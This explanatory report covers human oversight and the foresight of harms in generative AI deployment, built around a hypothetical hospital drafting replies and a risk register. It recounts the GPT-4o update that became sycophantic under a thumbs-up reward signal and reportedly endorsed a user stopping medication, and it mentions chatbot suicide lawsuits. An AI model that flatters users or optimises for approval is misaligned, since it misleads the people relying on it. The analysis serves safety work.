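# Human judgment about foreseeable consequences as a safeguard in generative AI deployment

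## What the safeguard is and where it acts

A generative model is an AI model that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. The developer builds the model and the deployer puts it to use, though one company can be both. Either can try to foresee what harm the model may do and, on that basis, hold back a release, correct an output, refuse an action or step in after launch. This is a form of human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and can correct, refuse or stop what it does. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and companies that sell chatbots leave much of it to users by advising them to check important answers, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

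In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a generative model to draft replies to patients' messages. It receives 500 messages a day, and 10 of the drafts contain an error that could hurt a patient. One patient, who takes 10 mg of methotrexate once a week for arthritis, writes to ask whether she can take it with food. The model's draft answers her question correctly but also reminds her to take her 10 mg every day. That is seven times her prescribed dose, and methotrexate taken daily can kill. The nurse who reads the draft has seen this mix-up before, checks the reminder against the prescription and deletes it.

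Four conditions had to hold for that to happen. First, the nurse expected this kind of harm, knowing that drafts sometimes list weekly drugs as daily ones. Second, the draft reached a person, because the hospital did not send it straight out. Third, the nurse recognised the error in this draft, which takes more than knowing that such errors occur. Fourth, the nurse could stop it, having the time to check the draft and the authority to delete the error. If any one of these conditions fails, the patient gets the wrong instruction. An alert nurse may notice an error that nobody had expected, but a hospital cannot depend on that.

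Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, suggest a similar rough measure, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. If 8 of the day's 10 harmful drafts reach a nurse, and the nurses recognise 6 of those 8 and stop all 6, the product is 0.8 × 0.75 × 1, or 0.6, and four harmful replies go out. A hospital that measured only its nurses would find a catch rate (the share of harmful items reaching a check that are stopped there) of 75%, and would miss the two drafts that no nurse saw. Even perfect nurses would stop only 8 of the 10. Expectation affects two of the terms in the formula, though it has no term of its own. The hospital sends its nurses the drafts it is worried about, which affects coverage, and the nurses look for the errors they have heard of, which affects detection.

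Each condition has failed in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The cases predate today's generative models, but any automated system can fail in the same ways.

- In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. Its training data held too few such scenes, so this was at least partly a failure of expectation.
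- Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a British health service, missed serious conditions such as heart attacks, according to concerns that the regulator raised in 2018. The EDPS uses it to show that a system will not necessarily pass a hard case to a person.
- Police officers in Durham kept the final decision on whether a suspect went into custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed a tool that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending. The EDPS takes this for undue deference. Frequent agreement alone does not show that the officers were wrong to agree, though it does raise the question of whether they would have recognised a bad score.
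- In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it.

Hospital staff may have the formal power to stop a system but be unable to use it in practice. The EDPS notes that staff may hesitate to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore asks whether operators can halt the whole system without risk of reprisal, whether they know the relevant field, and whether their employer caps the number of cases per shift.

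### Foreseeable and foreseen

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonably careful person could have expected it from the planned use or a likely misuse. It is foreseen if someone involved did expect it. The methotrexate error is foreseeable at any hospital because any hospital pharmacist could have predicted it, but whether it is foreseen depends on whether anyone asked the pharmacist.

The difference between a foreseeable harm and a foreseen one matters when something has gone wrong, because the remedies differ. If a harm was foreseeable and nobody foresaw it, the people responsible did not look hard enough. If somebody did foresee it, the knowledge either wasn't passed on or reached someone who did not act on it. The usual way to pass on such knowledge, for example from a pharmacist to a nurse, is a risk register, a written list of expected harms that gives each one's cause, severity, warning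 signs, safeguard and responsible person.

Some harms cannot be foreseen. Manheim and Homewood warn that the most advanced systems may create "unknown unknown" risks, which would undercut the premise that people can identify the risks in advance. A register does not help against such risks. The remaining options are to restrict how much the system can do and to monitor what happens.

### Limits set in advance and judgment at the time

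People can use foresight to write rules before a system runs or to make judgments while they watch it run. Manheim and Homewood argue that controlling a system requires either clearly defined limits or a person who decides in real time what is allowed. Medical infusion pumps have both. The machine has fixed dose ranges and flow rates, and staff monitor it.

A fixed limit is not subject to fatigue and works at speeds no person can match, as in Manheim and Homewood's example of a car's fuel injection. But for a limit to suffice without a person, someone must have described every situation in which it has to apply. That is feasible for a pump but much less so for a letter. If the hospital programmed a rule to block any draft with an unusually large dose of methotrexate, the draft in the example would still pass, because 10 mg is an ordinary dose and the error is in "every day". A second rule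 could block "daily" next to the drug's name, but a draft with "each morning" would pass. Manheim and Homewood conclude that some continuing human judgment is necessary where the limits are incomplete, though they add that this judgment has limits of its own.

They use "control" for both the fixed limit and the real-time judgment, "oversight" for governance and review after the fact, and "supervision" for all of it together. The EDPS uses "human oversight" for people who monitor a system, evaluate its decisions and can intervene, which is closer to the ordinary sense. The distinction holds whichever terms are used. So does their point that finding a dangerous output in testing before launch prevents nothing until somebody changes a limit or assigns a person to watch for it.

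### Four points of intervention

People can step in before release, before an output is used, before an agent acts, and after release.

Before release, the developer or deployer can withhold the system or narrow its use. The hospital might let the model draft replies about appointments but not about medicines. Once the system is running, a reviewer (the person who checks an output or proposed action before it takes effect) can correct or reject a draft, as the nurse did. Review is different for an agent, which is a generative model connected to tools so that it can run commands, send messages or change files as well as answer. If the hospital let an agent alter prescriptions in the patient record, the reviewer would be approving an action with immediate effects, often one step in a longer series. After release, staff can also read complaints and samples of the replies already sent, then restrict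 the system or switch it off.

The EDPS regards oversight of the running system as the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene before the output takes effect. Acting earlier also has an advantage, since a decision to keep the model away from medicines covers every draft it would have written about them, while a nurse's decision covers only one. The value of intervening after release depends heavily on whether the harm is reversible. Banks can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer they detect late, as Manheim and Homewood observe, but a hospital cannot take back tablets a patient has swallowed.

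In the usual sense, a person "in the loop" must act before the system can continue, like a nurse who has to press "send" on every reply. A person "on the loop" watches a system that runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong, like a nurse who monitors a dashboard while replies go out automatically. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces slightly different definitions from a 2019 EU expert group. The group defined "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which it said is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, and its definition of "on the loop" included intervention during design. Being on the loop takes far less labour, but it works only if the person can notice, understand and react to a problem before the harm occurs.

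A seller's assurance that a product has a "human in the loop" does not establish that anyone can stop a reply. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which a person approves a decision that the computer has in effect already made, so the person's presence is only for show. Mitchell and colleagues trace a separate history of the phrase in machine learning, where the person in the loop supplies feedback or labels data for training.

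### Why generated text is hard to check

Much of the older thinking about oversight concerned systems that give a score, such as a program that puts a patient's risk of readmission at 30%. Because the output is one number of a known kind, the hospital can set a threshold, compare a year of scores with what happened to the patients, and tell its staff how often the program is wrong.

A drafted reply is harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of generative models must evaluate open-ended output that often has no single correct answer. Two nurses could write good but quite different replies to the same worried patient. A draft can also be partly correct, as the one about methotrexate was, so confirming the first sentence doesn't show that the second is right. The reviewer also has to supply from memory whatever the draft leaves out.

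Language models also present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Hesitant or clumsy writing sometimes warns readers that a person doesn't know the subject well, but a model's prose may carry no such warning. One standard remedy, included in the EDPS checklist, is to show the reviewer a confidence score beside each output. But Ibrahim and colleagues report that current models cannot reliably express their own uncertainty, so a score that helps a reviewer using a conventional risk tool may mislead one checking a letter drafted by a model.

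### Automation bias and the leftover task

Difficult text matters more because reviewers tend not to be equally suspicious of every draft. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, follows Mosier and colleagues in calling the first a commission error and the second an omission error. A nurse who approves "every day" because the draft reads well makes a commission error. If the hospital's software highlights unusual doses in red, a nurse who approves the same line because nothing is red makes an omission error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more errors when the prescribing program failed to raise an alert than when they had no program at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes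 that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) traced this kind of problem to the job itself, which suggests that telling reviewers to concentrate is not enough. Writing about industrial plants and flight decks, she argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, plus the duty of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Both are hard. Taking over requires skills that decay without use and knowledge that is easy to recall only if people use it often. It also requires a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manually run plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Because takeovers happen under abnormal conditions, they also require more skill than usual, even though automation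 has left the operator with less practice.

Monitoring the computer is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. More fundamentally, if the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging its decisions. Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task".

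Only some of this applies to the nurse. The half-hour limit concerns a display on which almost nothing happens, whereas each draft is something new to read. She can also check a draft where an independent record exists, as with a methotrexate prescription. Checking comes closer to impossible when the draft contains a judgment she has no separate means of settling, such as whether a headache can wait until Monday. The concerns about rare events and loss of practice do apply. Only one draft in 50 is harmful, and nurses who approve drafts get less practice at writing replies. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would never acquire. Similarly, the hospital's present nurses used to write these replies themselves, but those it hires in five years may only ever have approved them. Mitchell and colleagues extend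 the argument to AI agents and hold that oversight wears down the overseer, though theirs is a position paper and cites only early evidence on agents.

Together, the EDPS and Bainbridge leave human review a rather narrow role. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not go into production at all. But reviewers get the least practice when intervention is seldom needed, which is why Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

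## Foreseeing the harms of a planned use

Reviewers who seldom see a harmful draft need to know what one looks like, so someone has to describe such drafts before the first reply goes to a patient. The usual procedure is to describe the use and its likely misuses, list everyone it could affect, trace how an output would lead to harm, rate each harm, and write down the warning signs and the conditions for stopping. The hospital needs at least a pharmacist, a nurse who answers messages, and a manager who can switch the model off to do this.

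### From a planned use to a list of harms

The description "drafts replies to patients" is too vague to work from. The team needs to know which patients write, what they ask about, how much of their records the model can see, who reads the draft, and what happens when that person is busy. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four traits worth adding to the description, because each makes a system more like an agent. The traits are how much the system works out for itself, how directly it affects the world without a person in between, how far it behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and how much its decisions depend on one another over time. The hospital's model has little direct effect as long as a nurse sends every reply. If the hospital later let it renew prescriptions, the team would need a new description and a new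 list of harms.

Most of the likely misuses are ordinary. A patient with chest pain may write a message instead of calling an ambulance, a daughter may write from her father's account, and a nurse at the end of a shift may press "send" without reading. Uses also change over time. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) mentions general-purpose classifiers that developers built to assess product reviews and people later used to predict suicidal intent.

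The developer's documentation may not help much. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the default template in place. Some of the remaining entries were too vague to be much more useful. One card for a video model gave the risk as "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to many different harms and suggests no remedy. Rao and colleagues recommend that every entry at least state the situation in which the harm might occur.

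The list of affected people should include those who never use the system. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of an academic whom students rate on a website. They ask how easily each person could be hurt and how much control that person has. At the hospital, the list would include the husband who fills his wife's pillbox according to the reply, and the patients who prefer to phone and may wait longer once staff move to the message queue. Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, observe that affected communities can often easily see harms that a technology's builders miss.

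For each person on the list, the team then writes out the steps by which an output could lead to injury. In the methotrexate example, a nurse misses the error and the patient trusts the hospital. Writing out the steps shows where someone could intervene, and it can also reveal indirect harms. Bliss and colleagues describe how self-driving cars might be more efficient per mile but still raise emissions if people travel more because of them. Similarly, if quick replies encourage patients to write more often, the nurses will have less time for each draft.

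A grid can help a team keep track of possible harms. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) use an "ethical matrix" in which each row is a group of people, each column is a way the system could go wrong, and each cell lists the resulting harms. If a cell is empty, the team has to find out whether there is no harm or nobody has thought about it.

Severity, likelihood and reversibility need separate ratings. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates severity and likelihood on separate scales from 1 to 7, and the likelihood rating depends on who receives the answer. Generic advice gets a higher score if the user's circumstances make it dangerous to follow. A patient who has taken methotrexate for ten years would probably question an instruction to take it "every day", while one who started last week might follow it. So the team has to estimate both how often the model makes the error and how often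 the error would injure someone, and it should make the second estimate with the new patient in mind.

Many organisations multiply severity by likelihood to get a single score, which can mislead. On scales of 1 to 7, a fatal but unlikely error (7 × 2) scores the same as a slightly rude tone in nearly every letter a hospital sends (2 × 7). Rating reversibility as well would distinguish the two, because the hospital can apologise for the tone later.

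Finally, the team writes down what staff would notice if the harm were starting to happen, and what would make the hospital stop using the model. It should do this before launch, because any threshold will look negotiable once the model is saving the nurses two hours a day.

### One row of the risk register

Suppose the hospital runs 2,000 old messages through the model before launch, and a pharmacist reads every draft. (These figures are invented, like the others in this example.) Two of the drafts turn a weekly medicine into a daily one. That suggests a rate of one in 1,000, or one such draft every two days at 500 messages a day. But two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about one in 8,000 to one in 280. The hospital could therefore see anywhere from one such draft every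 16 days to nearly two a day.

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Harm | A patient takes a weekly medicine every day because a reply told them to |
| People at risk | Patients on methotrexate or another weekly medicine, above all those who have just started it |
| Cause | The model writes "daily", "each morning" or similar where the prescription says weekly |
| Path to harm | The nurse approves the draft, the patient follows it, and the drug builds up to a toxic level |
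| Severity | 7 out of 7: can kill |
| Likelihood | About one draft in 1,000 before review, from two cases in 2,000 test messages |
| Reversibility | Low: a phone call can prevent further doses, but nobody can undo those already taken |
| Warning signs | A nurse corrects a dosing interval; a patient asks for a four-week supply again after four days; a patient on methotrexate reports mouth ulcers |
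| Safeguard | A nurse compares every dosing instruction with the prescription, which the software shows beside the draft |
| Stopping condition | One wrong interval reaches a patient, or nurses correct more than five in a week: the model stops drafting replies about medicines until the pharmacist has reviewed the cause |
| Responsible person | The chief pharmacist, who can order the stop without asking anyone |

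Two failures belong in the same row if the same concrete safeguard would detect or prevent both. This rule, from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), works well here, although it seems to have been written with software work in mind. Daily methotrexate and a daily dose of a weekly osteoporosis tablet share a row because comparing the draft with the prescription catches both. A draft that omits an allergy needs its own row. Advice such as "be more careful" does not count as a safeguard, because it would put every failure in the same row. Under this rule, it is also better to name the defect than the failure to notice it, so the cause of the two dosing errors is the wrong interval, not "the nurse did not check".

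### Ways of finding harms

The pharmacist knew about weekly medicines. There are several ways to search for harms that nobody on the team already knows about, and they reveal rather different ones.

In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that a year has passed and the project has failed badly, and each member writes down why. It takes an hour and lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends pre-mortems for AI projects and compares them to the wargames of defence and intelligence agencies. The comparison makes the method plausible but doesn't show how many harms pre-mortems find. They are also limited to what the participants know.

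Consulting the people affected brings in other knowledge. ECHO is one of the more carefully described attempts to collect their views, although it mostly consulted people standing in for those affected. For ECHO, Tantalaki and colleagues recruited 251 students at two European universities, most from computer science and related fields, and gave them a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each student then read two of 40 short scenarios about a biased system for diagnosing disease or hiring staff, and chose up to two harms from a list. GPT-4 answered the same questions for all 40 scenarios, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

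Many of the results were unsurprising. For example, when the diagnostic model was too simple for its task, 80% of answers mentioned damage to the patient's health. But when the hospital used the system in a role its designers had not intended, 42% of answers mentioned alienation, which a pharmacist checking for wrong doses would be unlikely to list.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the grid suggests. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the harms participants chose varied with the type of bias in eight combinations of field and stakeholder. The evidence was strong for one combination (p = 0.001), and four others passed only a lenient threshold of 0.10. Each scenario received about 16 answers on average. Some participants chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that involved no violence. Because participants chose from a list, the exercise could not identify harms the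 list omitted. Tantalaki and colleagues describe the results as perceptions and recommend that future studies include people who actually hold these roles.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make the system fail. Unlike a discussion, this gives the team real failures to examine. It is also much better than ordinary testing at finding rare errors. If the model gets the dosing interval wrong in one draft out of 1,000, a test on a single day's 500 messages will miss the error about 61% of the time. Suppose that all of these errors occur in drafts about weekly medicines, which make up one message in 20. The model then makes the error in one out of 50 of those drafts, and a test on 200 of them would miss it less than 2% of the time. But the testers must already suspect weekly medicines, so they depend on the pharmacist or some other method to know where to look.

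Incident databases are one source of such suspicions. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system is implicated. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives both definitions and treats the two databases as complementary. A team's choice of databases matters. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving minors, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

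The hospital cannot use these databases to estimate how often something goes wrong. They do not record how many times a system worked, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes systemic underreporting of AI harms. The databases also rely on media coverage, and a wrong dose in a private message rarely makes the news. The hospital's own records of medication errors are probably a better source for this row, even though most of those errors have nothing to do with AI.

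The easiest way to foresee harms is to ask a language model. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that researchers have built around this idea. AHA! writes examples of harm for each group of people, ExploreGen suggests uses and classifies their risk under the EU's AI Act, and Farsight retrieves incident reports that resemble the prompt a developer is working on.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, tested how good such suggestions are. They gave models 514 descriptions of AI technologies, taken from news articles, and asked for one negative impact of each. They rated 99% of GPT-4's answers very plausible. But they also sorted the answers into ten categories, and none of GPT-4's were about the safety of autonomous systems or about AI-generated content. Fewer than 1% were about governance, compared with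 7% of the impacts in the news sample, and 25% were about economic impacts, compared with 10% in the news. A much smaller model that they trained on news reports covered all ten categories, though 9% of its answers were not negative impacts.

Some of this comes from the design, because a model that may give only one answer will give its most obvious one, and might well have reached the other categories if asked for twenty. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) found similar narrowness in *Simulating Policy Impacts* when they asked GPT-4 for ten scenarios on each of ten broad themes. Nine of the ten scenarios under "well-being" discussed mental harm and none discussed physical harm. The researchers got better coverage by naming 50 specific impact types and asking for scenarios about each, although they discarded the scenarios for 11 of the types after checking them. Current models are far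 more capable than GPT-4 and may not have the same gaps. It still makes sense to give the model a list of categories, and to hold the pre-mortem first so that the model's fluent suggestions don't determine what people discuss.

Volunteer bias may also affect evaluations of all these tools. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who volunteer to test responsible AI (RAI) tools tend to care about the subject already, and that earlier studies did not control for this. A tool that helps a keen volunteer think of more harms may do little for a team that regards the exercise as paperwork.

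### Whether the predicted harms occur

No published study appears to have checked which of the harms a team predicted for an AI product later occurred. The studies above measure whether predictions are plausible, varied or widely shared. Checking predictions against outcomes is difficult partly because a good prediction may prevent the harm. If the hospital foresees the wrong dose and prevents every instance, the row in its register will look like a false alarm.

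The closest evidence comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about their material risks, including those from AI. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved, using 24 types of risk, and found that in 55% of cases the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand. Companies had disclosed it most often for systems they had supplied to others, in 58% of cases. Where a company had only deployed someone else's system, as the hospital would, it had disclosed the type of risk in 24% of cases.

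The type of harm mattered even more. Filings from before or just after the incident covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The companies also seemed to learn little from individual incidents. When a company had not disclosed the type of incident that occurred, it did so by its next filing in only 9% of cases.

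These figures measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they foresaw. Filings are for investors, so a company may foresee a harm to the public but leave it out because it expects no cost to itself. A company can also disclose a risk without having thought about it. Allmendinger and colleagues report that almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The share of incidents whose type did not appear in filings either before or after the incident fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, which may reflect better foresight or just longer lists of warnings.

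Rao and colleagues compared what people worry about with what goes wrong. They sorted developers' stated risks, researchers' published risks and 869 recorded incidents into the same categories.

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

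Developers gave more weight to bias (44% of their risks, against 27% of incidents) and technical failure (37% against 24%). These are shares of three separate lists, so they don't show whether anyone predicted a given incident. The incidents also come from news reports, which are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a slow loss of jobs. Still, the gap for malicious use is large, which suggests that a team of developers should ask someone else to write the misuse rows.

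### Why people miss foreseeable harms

Boyarskaya and colleagues borrow the term "failure of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for an impoverished picture of the future. They looked at 35 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that in 2020 began to require a statement of each paper's possible harms. Some authors treated harm as something that happens to companies or in wars. Others wrote that their work was theoretical and so had no impact to discuss, or that users would be to blame for any misuse. One team conceded that their method might fail and confuse engineers, but ruled out any negative consequences for society. Boyarskaya and colleagues also doubt that checklists solve the problem, because a general list takes little account of differences between technologies and may narrow the harms people think of.

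Even an imaginative team faces Collingridge's dilemma. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote Collingridge: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. Before launch, the hospital can alter anything but has never seen a real patient react to a draft. After two years it knows which drafts cause trouble, but it has already reassigned the staff who used to write the replies. Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 US government report that found correcting a software error after release costs 30 times as much as during design. A small trial eases the dilemma somewhat, since the hospital learns from real messages while it can still go back.

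Some harms are what Bliss and colleagues call "willfully unforeseen", because nobody wanted to look for them. Companies often reward staff for writing code and for other local benefits, and universities reward publications and grants, so few people gain anything by asking what could go wrong. Companies may also have a legal worry, because a register that lists a harm proves that they knew about it. How justified that worry is depends on what the law counts as foreseeable.

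### What the law counts as foreseeable

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse can meet this definition even if nobody foresaw it. A nurse sending drafts unread when the queue is long would probably count as misuse of this kind, whatever the instructions say. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 9 requires their developers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks in normal use, evaluate the risks from both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and repeat this throughout the system's life. Article 14, on human oversight, also refers to reasonably foreseeable misuse. Whether the hospital's drafting tool is high-risk depends on its exact function, for instance whether it counts as a medical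 device that needs outside approval.

The AI Act sets duties for developers before any harm occurs, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive governs liability after an injury. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. In judging whether a product was defective, a court considers its reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the directive's preamble can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration. A manufacturer may have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can limit that defence. The defence would be of little use for an error as well known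 as the methotrexate one, and under either law a company gains little by not looking for foreseeable harms.

In the United States, families suing over suicides they link to chatbots have argued that the companies should have foreseen the harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son died in 2024. She alleged that the company knew or should have known its design was dangerous to minors. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the death was foreseeable.

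The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They alleged that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and that the company had rushed the release of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI replied that November that his own misuse had caused or contributed to the harm, and it listed "unforeseeable use" among the kinds of misuse. It also cited its terms of use, which forbid users to seek help with self-harm. That rule weakens the claim that the use was unforeseeable, because a company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it. The rule may still matter to the separate question of who is responsible.

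Courts answer these questions after somebody has been hurt, when the harm looks more predictable than it did before. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some participants to judge in advance whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Others saw much the same evidence but were told that the flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. A procedure meant to reduce the bias made no significant difference.

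The same bias affects a hospital's internal inquiry, because the error in a draft looks obvious to anyone who knows what the patient did next. A dated register helps because it records which harms the team expected, and how likely it thought each one was, before anyone knew the outcome. The register can also be evidence against the hospital if its entry for a wrong dose lists a safeguard that nobody put in place.

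## Deciding whether and how widely to release

Once the hospital has listed the harms it expects, it has to decide whether to switch the model on, and for whom. A developer faces the same decision with each new model. Both can release the system to everyone, restrict who uses it or for what, release it in stages, delay it while staff fix a problem, or withhold it altogether.

### What speaks for each choice

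| Choice | What the hospital would do | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Draft replies to every message from the first day | The likely harms are minor, or staff can undo them | An unexpected error reaches every kind of patient at once |
| Restrict | Draft replies about appointments but not medicines | The danger lies in a use that the hospital can separate from the rest | Some uses overlap: a message about an appointment may also ask about a dose |
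| Stage | Start with one clinic and add others later | Nobody knows how often a harm occurs, and a few early cases would be tolerable | A short trial can miss a rare error |
| Delay | Wait until the software shows the prescription beside each draft | Staff will use the time to fix or test something specific | The benefits arrive later |
| Withhold | Keep the model away from patients' messages | The harm is grave and irreversible, and no available safeguard is good enough | The hospital gives up the benefits and learns little about the risk |

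Whether a release is reversible depends on both whether the company can withdraw the system and whether anyone can undo the harm. A company can usually replace a model it runs on its own servers within a day or so, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

Delay is a precaution that does little harm when the lost benefit is easy to make up. If the hospital's model would save the nurses two hours a day, a month's delay would lose them about 60 hours. That loss is worth accepting if the hospital spends the month building the display that shows the prescription, but not if nobody builds or tests anything, because then the delay makes no patient safer.

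A staged release has to last long enough to reveal the harm in question. Suppose the hospital starts with one clinic that receives 50 messages a day (another invented figure), and that one in 1,000 drafts gives a wrong dosing interval, as its test suggested. A two-week trial would produce 700 drafts, with about a 50% chance that none contained the error. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 drafts in a row without the error, which would take this clinic 60 days.

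OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text-generating model it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In the meantime, OpenAI and outside researchers studied misuse and ways to detect generated text, and by November the company reported no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding a model delays access only until other people build a similar one, and two computer science graduates had published their own replica of the full GPT-2 before OpenAI released it, using what they said was about $50,000 worth of computing.

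### GPT-4o: a launch despite the testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how a company made a release decision it came to regret.

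OpenAI checked each candidate model in several ways. Automated tests scored it on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to it, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Tests for fabricated answers and deception mainly tracked progress and did not block launches directly. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of users on the old one.

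The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal (a score that steers a model during training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers worried about changes in its tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either, even though its published rules for its models discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

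The company then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. To reduce the damage quickly, staff changed the system prompt late that night. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

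OpenAI could roll back the software in a day, but it could not undo anything users had done on ChatGPT's advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites user reports that ChatGPT had endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication, as well as OpenAI's estimate of 500 million weekly users. Such reports show what the model could write, but not how many people followed its advice.

Of the four conditions that the nurse's correction depended on, only one clearly held here, since the model reached people who could examine it before launch. Expectation and recognition each failed in part. OpenAI had foreseen sycophancy but had not tested for it or explicitly told the testers to look for it, and the testers noticed a problem that they couldn't name. The people with the power to stop the launch gave the testers' impressions less weight than the numbers.

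In Willison (2025), *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, the software developer Simon Willison called it the "biggest miss" that automated evaluations and A/B tests could overrule the vibe checks. He seems right about this launch, but never letting tests overrule vibe checks would be a poor general rule. OpenAI does not say how often its testers feel that a model is slightly off, and if they feel this about every update, blocking on that basis would stop every update.

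A better reason to distrust the numbers is that OpenAI judged the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used to train the model. People tend to like flattery, so the sycophancy that made the model harmful would also help it do well in the A/B test. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it judged its drafts by patient satisfaction, because a patient may well give five stars to a warm, clear answer about methotrexate that is wrong.

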